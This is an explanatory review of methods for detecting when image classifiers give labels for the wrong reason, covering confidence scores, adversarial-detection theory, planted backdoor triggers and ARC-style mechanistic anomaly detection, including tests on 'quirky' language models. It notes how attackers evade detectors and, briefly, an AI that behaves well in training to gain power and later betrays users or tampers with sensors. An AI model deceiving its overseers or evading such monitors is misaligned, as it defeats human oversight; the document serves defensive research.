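In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) produced such pictures with a network that can run backwards. It turns a picture into a list of as many numbers as the picture has pixel values, and can recover the picture exactly from that list, whereas an ordinary network discards information. In the ImageNet version, 1,000 of these numbers are the logits, and only they determine the label.

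The researchers took the logits from one photograph and all the other numbers from a second photograph, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same logits as the first. If the first photograph showed a dog and the second a bus, the new picture would look like a bus, but the network would give it the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes, including "dog", as it gave the dog photograph.

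The reversible network failed this way despite being about as accurate as two standard networks. It mislabelled 29.5% of ImageNet's test pictures, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 30.4% for ResNet18. A standard ResNet-152 failed in the same way when the researchers adjusted pictures step by step until it gave them approximately the logits of a different picture.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards logits that predict the label but doesn't require them to reflect everything in the picture that bears on the class. In one test, a network had to tell which of two spheres in 100 dimensions a point lay on, one with a radius of 1 and the other with a radius of 10. It got every point right, yet they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer.

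Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that networks trained to resist small perturbations were more likely than ordinary ones to keep a label after the object itself had changed.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) matched a network's responses across a whole layer instead of only its logits. In the study of human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same colour. To make a metamer for a network, the researchers started with random noise and adjusted it until the network's responses at a chosen layer nearly equalled its responses to a particular photograph. The responses at every later layer then nearly matched too. The researchers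 kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its responses to the two matched far more closely, on three measures, than its responses to random pairs of pictures.

People sorted metamers made for ten vision networks into 16 categories. They did worse when the matched layer was later in the network, and for the last layers their accuracy was close to chance. Many of those metamers looked like noise, although the networks labelled them as reliably as the original photographs.

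These matches were very close but not exact, so a sensitive enough detector might still find a difference. The reversible network provides the exact matches that the second premise requires. Both studies generated their matching pictures computationally. Two unaltered photographs of different things may never share all 1,000 logits exactly, though their logits can be so close that a practical detector cannot distinguish them.

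The layers before the matched one generally responded differently to a metamer and its photograph, so the argument doesn't apply to detectors that use those earlier responses.

### Confidence and energy

A detector can be useful without being perfect. Even if some labels with the wrong cause have the same output as labels with the right cause, the outputs of the two groups may still differ on average. A detector could then identify many of the labels with the wrong cause, though it would also flag some with the right cause.

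The most common score for this purpose is the maximum softmax probability, which is simply the confidence in the chosen label. Another is the energy score, which uses the size of the logits as well as the differences between them:

energy score = log(exp(logit 1) + exp(logit 2) + …)

The energy score is usually close to the largest logit. In the earlier example, a cow with logits of 12 and 6 and an empty meadow with logits of 4 and −2 got the same confidence, but the cow's energy score is 12.0 and the meadow's is 4.0. The score can therefore reveal a picture with only weak evidence for every class. Papers often put a minus sign in front of the score, so that low energy means a normal picture.

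How well confidence works depends on the kind of error. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, tested it on two networks that classify the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The table gives the AUC, here the chance that a random picture without the problem gets a higher confidence than a random picture with it:

| Problem | VGG16 | ViT-B/16 |
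|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture with the wrong label | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unfamiliar picture: a scene | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Unfamiliar picture: house numbers | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Attack that barely changes the label (Carlini–Wagner) | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Attack that keeps raising a wrong class (PGD) | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack, as the researchers configured it, stopped with the wrong class only slightly ahead of the right one, so low confidence revealed the attack. PGD continued until the wrong label had high confidence, and confidence then detected the attack little better than chance. An attacker can therefore evade a confidence-based detector by continuing until the wrong label has high confidence.

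Energy does not always improve on confidence. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared the two scores on ordinary pictures, using four networks on each of four datasets. The average AUC for telling right labels from wrong ones was 0.876 for confidence and 0.784 for energy. They suggest that energy did badly because they had trained only the last layer of each network, which left the overall scale of the logits arbitrary.

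Energy often does better on pictures of new classes, but this depends heavily on the network. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) gives results for networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Of its five sets of unfamiliar pictures, SSB-hard has classes that closely resemble ImageNet's, while iNaturalist consists of plants that are easier to tell apart from them:

| Network and score | SSB-hard | iNaturalist | Average of five sets |
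|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, confidence | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-18, energy | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| MobileNetV3-L, confidence | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| MobileNetV3-L, energy | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| ConvNeXt-B, confidence | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| ConvNeXt-B, energy | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

With the first two networks, energy has a small advantage on average but does worse on the classes most like ImageNet's. With ConvNeXt-B, it is nearly useless. One way to deal with such differences is to use more than one score. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) note in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* that researchers usually test how well scores detect mistakes and how well they detect unfamiliar pictures separately. They tested both together and found that pairs of scores were substantially more reliable than single ones.

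An average also gives little information about the errors that matter most. In Kalita and Singh's tests, about 600 pictures per run had a confidence of at least 0.9, and 15 of them had the wrong label. A system that accepts every label with at least that confidence would accept all 15. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that confidence is a single number computed from the last layer's response, so the response can change in many directions while the confidence stays almost the same.

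### Why shortcuts leave no trace in the scores

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that better scores of the same kind as confidence and energy will not solve the problem. These scores indicate how unsure a classifier is about which of its labels to choose, but detecting new classes requires knowing whether any of the labels fits.

A classifier can be unsure about an ordinary picture and confident about an unfamiliar one. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so low confidence in those cases is reasonable. When the researchers compared only those photographs with photographs of new classes, the AUC for telling them apart was about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of ImageNet's classes, got scores indistinguishable from those of ordinary photographs. Across 14 models, a cut-off that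 accepted 95% of ordinary pictures also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

Several popular remedies don't remove the difficulty:

- Training a network to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar pictures helped it detect most kinds of new class. It also lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on known classes in altered form.
- Adding a class for "anything else" worked only for things like the examples used in training. One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but not hamsters or mice.
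- Some methods measure how much the choice of model is still open given the training data, for instance by comparing several trained networks. This uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow, although the world still contains just as many things that the data left out.

Larger models do better, but performance improves slowly with size. Even with a very large model trained on pictures from across the internet, some new classes produced internal responses that the researchers could not separate from those of known classes.

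These results fit the benchmark figures. Uncertainty about the label is a good way to detect ordinary mistakes and a less reliable way to detect unfamiliar pictures, but it does not help when an attacker has raised the classifier's confidence.

A shortcut on an ordinary picture is even harder to detect from the output, because the label can be right, the picture familiar, and the classifier's confidence high. A detector compares an output with the outputs on normal pictures. If nearly every training picture of a cow shows grass, the normal logit for "cow" already includes whatever the grass contributes.

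The toy dumbbell rules s = 6m − 2 and s = 6a − 2 give the same output on every picture that contains both metal and an arm, or neither. Their average outputs over any set of such pictures are therefore also the same, and no calculation on those outputs can show which classifier relies on the arm.

On less typical pictures, a label with the wrong cause can get a higher confidence than one with the right cause. Under the rule s = 3m + 3a − 2, a weightlifter holding a dumbbell gets a confidence of 0.98, with the arm and the metal contributing equally. A dumbbell on the floor gets 0.73, entirely because of the metal, which is the intended cause. A detector that rejects anything below 0.9 therefore accepts the first label and rejects the second.

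Misclassification benchmarks can't reveal the wrong cause behind a correct label either. They count a correct label as a success whatever caused it, so a detector would score lower if it flagged correct labels that the classifier based on grass. Tests can expose reliance on a feature like grass only when it appears without the object, and the classifier's confidence is often high in those cases. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* reports that, for grey-hair classifiers, using confidence to detect out-of-distribution pictures gave an AUC of 0.90 on unrelated pictures but only 0.68 on pictures of bald men.

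### How a detector becomes a classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting tampering in a picture is almost as hard as working out its correct label, at least if computing time doesn't matter.

The classifier and its detector together form one program that either labels a picture or rejects it. The program is robust on an unaltered picture x at distance e if it labels x correctly and, for every picture within distance e of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the picture. The definition works with any measure that behaves like a distance.

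From this program, one can build a classifier that never rejects anything. Given a picture z, it follows two rules:

1. If the program labels z, use that label.
2. If the program rejects z, search all the pictures within e/2 of z for one that the program doesn't reject, and use the label of that picture.

The new classifier gives the correct label for every z within e/2 of x. If the program labels z, the label is correct, because z is within e of x and the program makes no uncaught mistakes that close to x. If the program rejects z, the search must find something, because x is within e/2 of z and the program doesn't reject x. The search may find another picture y first, but y is at most e/2 from z, and z is at most e/2 from x, so y is at most e from x. Since the program didn't reject y, its label for y is correct.

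A detector that is robust to changes of 8/255 thus gives a classifier that is robust to changes of 4/255. Tramèr compares this to codes for sending messages, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half that number. The classifier would be too slow to use because it searches an astronomical number of pictures, but it needs no more training data than the detector did.

The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust at e/2 can be turned into a slow detector that is robust at e. The detector rejects z if any picture within e/2 of it gets a different label. If the detector accepts some z within e of x, the picture halfway between them has the same label as z. That picture is within e/2 of x, so the classifier labels it correctly, which means z's label is correct too. This detector also rejects unaltered pictures on which the classifier isn't robust.

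Tramèr used the first result to check the claims for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported performance implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One detector, for example, was reportedly robust on at least 75% of CIFAR-10 pictures against changes with a length of 2.9. That implies a slow classifier with at least 75% accuracy against changes of 1.45, when the best known classifier reached 30%.

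This doesn't prove that the claims were false, since unlimited computing time might make robust classification easier. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely because the evidence suggests that robustness is limited mainly by data. Most of the tests had used only fixed attacks, and many proposed detectors have failed against attackers who knew how the detectors worked. Results from methods with a mathematical guarantee closely match the theorem. At the time, a guaranteed classifier reached 39% accuracy against changes of 4/255, and a guaranteed detector reached 37% against changes of 8/255.

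The proof assumes nothing about how the detector works, so it also applies to detectors that read the network's internal responses. But the theorem covers only small changes made by an attacker who can try all of them. It doesn't apply to shortcuts. It doesn't apply to planted patches either, because a patch's size is usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, and that measure doesn't behave like a distance.

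### Agreement across altered copies

The argument from equal outputs applies when the detector gets only one output for each picture. A detector that can also run the classifier on other pictures has more information. It can make slightly altered copies of a picture, for example by blurring it or reducing the number of colours, and check whether the label stays the same.

Kalita and Singh tested this with six mild alterations: a 2-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their score combines the share of altered copies that keep the label with how much the confidence changes.

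They also proved a simple condition for when such a check can help. Suppose the leading class is ahead of the next by a margin g. To change the label, an alteration has to lower the leading logit, raise another one, or both, by at least g in total. If d is the length of the change to the whole list of logits, this requires

g ≤ √2 × d

If a picture of a cow has logits of 12 and 6, the margin is 6, and the pair of logits has to move a distance of at least 4.2 before the label can change. A label with a large margin will therefore usually stay the same when the picture is altered, but the margin could already be read from the original output. The altered copies add information only if the alterations tend to have different effects on rightly and wrongly labelled pictures with the same original logits.

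Among ordinary pictures with similar margins, the size of the reaction barely predicted errors, with an AUC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. The combined score did worse than plain confidence in every family of networks that Kalita and Singh tested, and it took about 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

At a budget of 2/255, however, the combined score separated attacked pictures from clean ones with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. A value below 0.5 means that the attacked pictures tended to have higher confidence than the clean ones. Capelli and colleagues found something similar with feature squeezing, which compares the outputs before and after removing detail from the picture. Against PGD, it reached 0.91 on VGG16 and 0.81 on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 for confidence. These checks probably work because a perturbation depends on precise pixel values, which blurring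 and compression disturb. An attacker who knows about the check can look for perturbations that survive the alterations, although far fewer of those attacks changed the label in Kalita and Singh's tests.

A label that stays the same when the image is altered can still be wrong. A ResNet-18 trained on retinal scans labelled 63% of the test scans correctly, but it kept its label for about 90% of the altered copies that differed from the original. Part of this gap came from the test scans having a different mix of diagnoses from the training scans, and the rest remained after several kinds of retraining.

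Mild alterations also can't expose a shortcut. Blurring or brightening a picture of a cow leaves the grass in place, so a classifier that relies on grass will give every copy the same label. A planted patch may also survive these changes if it is bold enough. To expose these causes, an alteration has to change the suspected feature and leave the object unchanged.

### Many queries to a closed classifier

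*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) describes a program that uses an image generator to create a picture and change one feature at a time, then records how the classifier's logit changes. A separate vision-language model classifies each feature as relevant or irrelevant to the task. If changing an irrelevant feature moves the logit by more than a set amount, the program reports that feature as spurious. For a classifier that detects glasses, changes to eyebrows, facial expression or sunlight lowered the confidence and sometimes changed the label.

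The program tracks the logit as well as the label, so it could show that an arm raises the "dumbbell" logit even when the metal alone would have been enough for the classifier to choose that label.

The method has two practical limits. The generator can't separate features perfectly, so changing the glasses may also alter the eyebrows a little. The program also usually chooses which features to try by computing gradients through the classifier, which requires access to its weights. The researchers describe a slower version that needs only the classifier's outputs.

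Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, dispense with access to the network altogether. Their method looks for words that describe what a class responds to, using only the probabilities that the classifier returns:

1. An image generator draws a picture from a short description.
2. The classifier returns its probability for the class under study.
3. A program turns this into a brief verbal comment, such as that the confidence has improved but is still very low.
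4. One language model suggests how to change the description, and another rewrites it.

The loop runs for up to 1,000 steps. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two powerful processors, so a full run takes roughly four hours per class. The method also keeps a list of successful descriptions and tests each word in them by generating a picture from that word alone.

The researchers had a vision-language model describe the generated pictures that scored highly on the classifier of landbirds and waterbirds, and counted the most frequent descriptions. These included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds, which matches the known shortcut. They then used the words to find training pictures in which the bird and the background probably didn't match, and retrained the classifier with more emphasis on the group it classified least accurately. Accuracy on that group reached 88.6%.

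The frequency of water alone does not quite prove that it raised the score, because image generators also learned from photographs and will often put a waterbird on water whether or not this affects the score. Testing the word "water" alone, as the method does elsewhere, would give stronger evidence. The search also began from the phrase "a picture of a bird", so it relied on a hint about the subject.

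Carnemolla and colleagues recover a description of the class, not the cause of a particular label. If water raises the score for "waterbird", there is reason to suspect every waterbird label on a watery background, but some of those labels will depend more on the bird than on the water. The method can also find only causes that a short phrase can describe and a generator can draw. It would probably miss faint noise or an arbitrary planted patch, because nothing would lead the search towards a pattern with no obvious name.

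Even unlimited queries cannot always reveal what caused a label. The scores of the two tampered airplane classifiers described earlier match on every possible picture, although the patch causes the label in one and the airplane causes it in the other.

### Splitting a class into parts

The output could also reveal more if the classifier divided a class into subcategories and scored each one, as Stuart Armstrong suggested. Training pictures of dumbbells, for example, contain both metal with knobs on the ends and flexed arms. The classifier would distinguish these two features and score a new picture on each, rather than only on its overall resemblance to the training pictures. A bare arm would then score high for arms and low for metal, which is a warning that the label may be wrong.

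In the toy classifier, this means reporting m and a as well as their sum:

| Picture | m | a | s = 3m + 3a − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weightlifter with a dumbbell | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Dumbbell on the floor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bare arm | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The dumbbell on the floor and the bare arm no longer have equal outputs, so the second premise fails for this pair. But the sub-detectors give conflicting scores for both pictures, and those scores don't show which picture should get the label. Armstrong proposed that the system ask people whether they meant the metal or the arm. Their reply would settle all later pictures of the same kind, so a few questions could cover many pictures.

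When the sub-detectors agree, as they do for the weightlifter, they give no warning. That is acceptable if the classifier then uses the metal, but agreement alone doesn't show which part a label depended on. A network also may not divide a class the way people would. It might separate left arms from right arms, or split the class by lighting, and never isolate the metal.

Later methods automate the division by training several classifiers to disagree. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) gives a single network several final layers, called heads. All the heads must fit the labelled training pictures, but training also rewards them for giving different answers on a second, unlabelled set. A small amount of extra information, such as a few labels, is then used to choose among the heads. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) applies the same principle to separate models.

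Both methods address the hardest case for ordinary training, in which the shortcut and the object always occur together. *Diversify and Disambiguate* created such a case by removing every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the Waterbirds dataset. In tests with a complete correlation, *Agree to Disagree* found that ordinarily trained models used only the simplest feature that predicted the label, while models trained to disagree also used other features.

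For dumbbells, one head might learn s = 6m − 2 and another s = 6a − 2. The unlabelled pictures must include some bare arms or some dumbbells on the floor, because the two rules can give different answers only on those. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines the spurious ratio as the share of pictures on which a shortcut gives the same label as the true rule. The ratio is close to 1 in the training set. If it is 1 in the unlabelled set, pressure to disagree can't separate the metal from the arm, and may push one head towards a rule based on neither.

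If some unlabelled pictures break the usual pairing, disagreement between heads can therefore expose a shortcut that nobody had thought of, which confidence and altered copies can't do. It offers little protection against a planted trigger. If none of the unlabelled pictures contain the trigger, training never rewards one head for ignoring it, and all the heads may respond to it in the same way.

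## Looking inside the network for an unusual cause

In the tampered airplane classifier, the planted patch shows up in the responses before the score but not in the score itself. But a large network has millions of such responses, and someone has to know which ones to compare. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging a label because the network produced it in an unusual way. Ideally it would work without anyone first finding out what each part of the network does.

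### The diamond and the cameras

In ARC's main example, a program predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour. In every training example, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. Then a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. A good program will predict that the cameras will keep showing a diamond, but anyone who concludes from this that the diamond is safe will be wrong.

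ARC proposes finding an explanation for the program's predictions on the training examples, then checking whether it also covers the new prediction. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. After the theft, it stays the same because the robber chose an object that reflects light in the same way, so the normal explanation no longer applies.

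More generally, let f be a number computed from the model's output, such as a logit, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted examples. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the deviation

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the same reasons that make f vary among the trusted examples.

The tampered classifier's score is s = 6r + 6p − 2, where r is the response to airplanes and p is the response to the patch. The patch switches r off. Suppose half the trusted pictures show airplanes and none contain the patch. Then r averages 0.5, the score averages 1, and all the variation in the score comes from r.

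| Picture | s | Deviation from average | Part due to r | Part due to p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Truck with the patch | 4 | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| Airplane with the patch | 4 | 3 | −3 | 6 |

A detector using this division would flag both pictures with the patch, including the one with the correct label. In the other tampered classifier, where the patch acts only if there is no airplane, the airplane would account for the whole deviation in the last row, and the detector would accept the label. The division therefore distinguishes two classifiers with the same output on every picture.

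The calculation works because the toy score is a sum of two known responses. ARC wrote in 2022 that it did not yet have an adequate notion of an explanation for real networks. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* notes that "anomalous mechanisms" has no generally accepted formal definition, and suggests that finding one may be the biggest part of the problem.

A label can also have several normal reasons, and the trusted examples may include a few bad ones. ARC suggests choosing a small number ε larger than the likely share of bad examples. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on trusted examples is "plausibly good". The detector flags a new case if even one plausibly good set fails to account for it.

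Suppose 90% of a classifier's "dumbbell" labels on trusted pictures come from round weights, 9.5% from hexagonal weights and 0.5% from a watermark, and ε is 1%. The two kinds of weight together account for 99.5%, so they form a plausibly good set without the watermark, and the detector flags any label that comes from the watermark. Without the hexagonal weights, the other causes account for only 90.5%, so every plausibly good set includes hexagonal weights and the detector accepts labels that come from them. However, the detector would also flag labels that come from a genuine dumbbell design if that design accounted for only 0.5%.

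Standard anomaly detection looks for inputs that are unlike the training data. ARC points out that a model can process an ordinary input abnormally, as with the perturbed panda, or an odd input normally, as with the dumbbell on the Moon.

Planted triggers are a convenient test because the experimenter knows which labels came from the trigger. The detector has to recognise a picture with the trigger when the network receives it. ARC expects this to be much easier than examining a network in advance and deciding whether it has a trigger.

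### Jittering the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, built a detector that doesn't need an explanation of the network. It tests whether the label of a new picture depends on the same weights as the labels of trusted pictures:

1. Nudge all the trained weights slightly at random. To keep the network close to its trained state, also pull the weights towards low loss on one set of trusted pictures and back towards their original values.
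2. Compute the loss on the new picture and on each picture in a second trusted set. Nobody has labelled the new picture, so the loss measures how well the nudged network still predicts the label that the original network gave.
3. Repeat from the nudged weights. In the image experiments, the researchers did this 2,000 times and discarded the first 250 results, which left 1,750 losses for each picture.
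4. Correlate the losses of the new picture with those of each trusted picture, and combine the correlations into one score.
5. Flag the picture if the score is low.

The toy classifier can illustrate this too. Write its score as s = Ar + Bp − 2, where training set both A and B to 6, and suppose four nudges change them as follows:

| A | B | Loss: trusted airplane | Loss: new airplane | Loss: truck with the patch |
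|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.007 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The losses of the two airplanes rise and fall together, so their correlation is 1. The correlation between the trusted airplane and the truck is 0. In a real network, some weights, such as the constant in the "airplane" score, affect both kinds of picture, so the correlation for a picture with a trigger will usually be low but not zero.

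Keenan and colleagues tried several ways of combining the correlations. The simplest averages them over all the trusted pictures. Another averages them within each class and takes the highest result, since a cat picture should behave like the trusted cats but not necessarily like the trusted trucks. A third also groups by class, but replaces the correlation with a measure that falls if one picture's losses are higher or vary more than the other's. This helps because pictures with triggers tend to have higher and more variable losses when the weights change.

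### Why a trigger hides in flat directions

Someone who plants a trigger wants the network to stay accurate on ordinary pictures. Moving the weights in some directions, called sharp, quickly changes the loss on those pictures, while moving them in flat directions hardly changes it. A trigger that relied on sharp directions would tend to damage ordinary accuracy, which routine tests could reveal, so a well-hidden trigger has to rely mostly on flat ones. In the toy classifier, B is perfectly flat because p is 0 in every ordinary picture, so B could be 6 or 600 without changing their scores.

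To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses of two pictures is

sum over all directions of (g × g′) / (βλ + γ)

Here g and g′ are the rates at which the two losses change as the weights move in a given direction, and λ is the sharpness of that direction for the trusted pictures. The constants β and γ set the strength of the two pulls on the weights. A direction contributes to the sum only if both losses change along it. The losses on trusted pictures change mostly along sharp directions, and the losses on pictures with the trigger change more along flat ones, so few directions change both much. The random nudges also move the weights further in flat directions, where λ is small, so the loss on a picture with the trigger varies a lot while the losses on trusted pictures barely change.

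Keenan and colleagues checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to measure every direction, trained on shrunken pictures of handwritten digits. For ordinary pictures, the 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the loss's sensitivity to the weights, while for pictures with the trigger it took 1,605 directions to reach 90%. The theory predicts that detection works when a certain quantity is above 1, and in this network it was 1.15, a fairly narrow margin. The derivation also relies on an approximation that is not strictly valid for real networks, so it offers an intuition for why detection works but does not guarantee that it will.

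The argument doesn't apply to natural shortcuts. Responding to bird feeders lowers the loss on many ordinary hummingbird pictures, so changing the weights involved would raise that loss. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect those weights to lie in flat directions or the detector to flag labels that depend on them.

### Results on planted triggers

Keenan and colleagues tested the detector on BackdoorBench, a public collection of tampered networks, using 25 combinations of trigger and dataset. They compared methods by a defence rating:

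rating = (fall in the trigger's success rate − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2

Doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. A defence that cuts the trigger's success from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy by two percentage points scores 0.94. Rejecting an ordinary picture counts as a loss of accuracy.

The table gives the average ratings for networks trained on sets in which 5% of the pictures were poisoned, meaning they contained the trigger and had the attacker's chosen label. STRIP, the best of the other methods overall, blends each picture with others and measures how uncertain the network's labels become.

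| Dataset | STRIP | Weight jitter, one picture at a time | Weight jitter, all pictures together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| Traffic signs | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

The last column is for a version that runs once all the test pictures are available and also uses the correlations between them. Pictures with the same trigger depend on the same weights, which probably makes them easier to pick out as a group.

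The one-at-a-time version does better overall, 0.93 against 0.83, largely because its scores are more consistent across datasets. A method that removes suspicious neurons scored 0.931 on CIFAR-10, almost the same as weight jitter, but only 0.593 on Tiny-ImageNet.

When only 0.1% of the training pictures were poisoned, weight jitter scored 0.63 and the best rival scored 0.59, both close to the 0.5 given for doing nothing. Examining all the pictures together raised the score to 0.70. Part of the drop may come from the scoring method, since a trigger that seldom works leaves little for a defence to prevent.

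The ratings are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers gave each detector the cut-off that maximised its rating. Finding that cut-off requires knowing which pictures contain the trigger. A user without that knowledge might choose a cut-off that rejects 5% of the trusted pictures.

The method is slower than STRIP, taking about 0.12 seconds per picture on a powerful processor compared with 0.003 seconds. Using 250 rounds of nudges cuts this to about 0.015 seconds with little loss of performance. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs only on the pictures it flags as suspicious.

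### Perturbed and unfamiliar pictures

The evidence beyond triggers is preliminary. Keenan and colleagues tested four kinds of adversarial attack on a single CIFAR-10 network, using the version of the detector that examines all the pictures together. The AUC was 0.98 for PGD and between 0.88 and 0.97 for the other three. These results are good, but none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

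For out-of-distribution pictures, the researchers changed the method to track the whole list of probabilities instead of the loss for one label. On CIFAR-10, the one-at-a-time version separated known classes from similar new ones with an AUC of 0.865, compared with 0.880 for plain confidence and 0.906 for a method that finds the nearest training pictures in the network's internal responses. On pictures very unlike the training data, the version that uses all the pictures together reached 0.939, compared with 0.930 for the best rival. So far, weight jitter has no clear overall advantage on unfamiliar pictures.

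An earlier test gave a more discouraging result. EleutherAI's *mad research update*, published by an AI research group in 2024, describes an exploratory experiment with a simple detector. The detector measured how far the internal responses to a new picture were from the average response to trusted pictures:

distance² = sum over directions of (departure from average / typical variation)²

A departure of 1 counts for little in a direction where trusted pictures often differ by 2, but for a lot in a direction where they seldom differ by more than 0.1. On a standard classifier, this method detected adversarial pictures with an AUC of about 0.8, depending on the layer. On a classifier trained to resist attacks, it did no better than chance, while a detector based on the estimated effect of each response on the output did slightly better. EleutherAI did not test attacks designed to fool the detectors.

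The detector may have failed because altering a picture to change a robust network's label tends to add recognisable parts of the new class. If those parts activate the network's usual responses to that class, the network may have produced the label in a fairly normal way, and the detector would have little unusual to find.

EleutherAI ran its main experiments on language models. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of a set of names like "Alice", and to use a faulty rule when it contained one like "Bob". The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names, then were tested on recognising the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

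They concluded that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks". The best detector for addition reached an AUC of 1.00 on both models. For judging whether a text was positive or negative, the best AUCs were 0.76 and 0.74. For questions about city populations, they were 0.99 for one model and 0.58 for the other, although both had learned the faulty rule. The population test was unusually hard because the correct answers were nearly all "true" in the trusted questions and "false" in the test questions.

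Keenan and colleagues' detector later got a perfect score on a similar model. But that model did arithmetic, where the older detectors had also done well, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. The new detector has not yet been tested on the tasks where the older ones failed.

An attacker who trains a model can also make its internal responses look normal when the trigger is present. This limits how much we can trust any detector that relies on those responses.

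### False alarms from harmless novelty

A detector that flags whatever differs from the trusted examples will also flag correct results reached in a new way. A former ARC researcher argues in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that this could happen constantly. In one example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal a diamond, and the AI guarding it stops them with its own swarm. The diamond is safe, but the detector would flag the defense because it is new.

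The author's colleagues agreed that such an outlandish event would probably raise a false alarm. The author expected one even if the robber merely brought a different kind of drill, but the colleagues disagreed. The author doubted that this disagreement had a clear meaning yet, because ARC had nothing close to a working algorithm for the general problem.

Part of the difficulty is that whether a reason counts as unusual depends on how broadly the usual one is described. If the usual reason for the label "dumbbell" is a bar with round weights, then hexagonal weights are an anomaly, but if it is anything that tends to accompany dumbbells, even an arm is normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* makes a similar point about an AI that behaves well in training only as a way to gain power. When it betrays its users, it is still acting for its usual reason, at least if that reason is described broadly.

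Experiments suggest that quite small changes to a picture can alter its path through an image classifier. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, sorted a network's responses at several layers into groups of similar responses. A picture's path is the list of groups it falls into, one for each layer. They then tested a hair-colour classifier on portraits rotated by up to 10 degrees, shifted by up to 5% and resized by up to 10%. Accuracy stayed at about 90%, but the group changed in 23% of cases. A detector that flagged every change of path would therefore flag many correctly labelled portraits. Adding altered portraits to the trusted set might reduce such alarms, but only for alterations that someone had anticipated.

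Rare paths were nevertheless a good sign that a picture was unfamiliar. A version of the method that describes each layer by a few summary statistics had an average AUC of 0.97 on each of three datasets, compared with 0.72 to 0.96 for confidence. The unfamiliar pictures included random noise, which is easy to recognise, and a collection that Kroeger and Bindschaedler had also used to tune the method. As the portraits show, a rare path doesn't indicate whether the label had a wrong cause.

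ARC proposed using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, so that a detector doesn't flag harmless novelty. If the diamond is safe, that one fact explains both the camera picture and the plate reading, however the AI protected it. If someone has tampered with the sensors, each reading needs its own explanation. A detector could therefore accept a new explanation as long as it traces both readings to a common cause.

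A related idea is to remove some of the AI's actions and see whether the sensors then contradict each other, as they might if the AI had tampered with only one of them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* argues that an honest AI could fail this test. If the AI is defending the cameras against a robber who is tampering with them, removing half of the defence also makes the cameras disagree. Neither idea usually works for an image classifier, because it receives a single photograph and has no second sensor to compare.

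### When one explanation covers good and bad cases

In the comments on ARC's post, Ramana Kumar raised the opposite worry, that the detector might miss a case it should flag. An explanation of the predictions describes the network's weights and responses rather than the diamonds themselves. The network might predict a stable diamond using responses that only roughly track whether an object stays in place. In a new case, the same responses could lead to the same prediction for the same internal reason, even though the diamond was gone.

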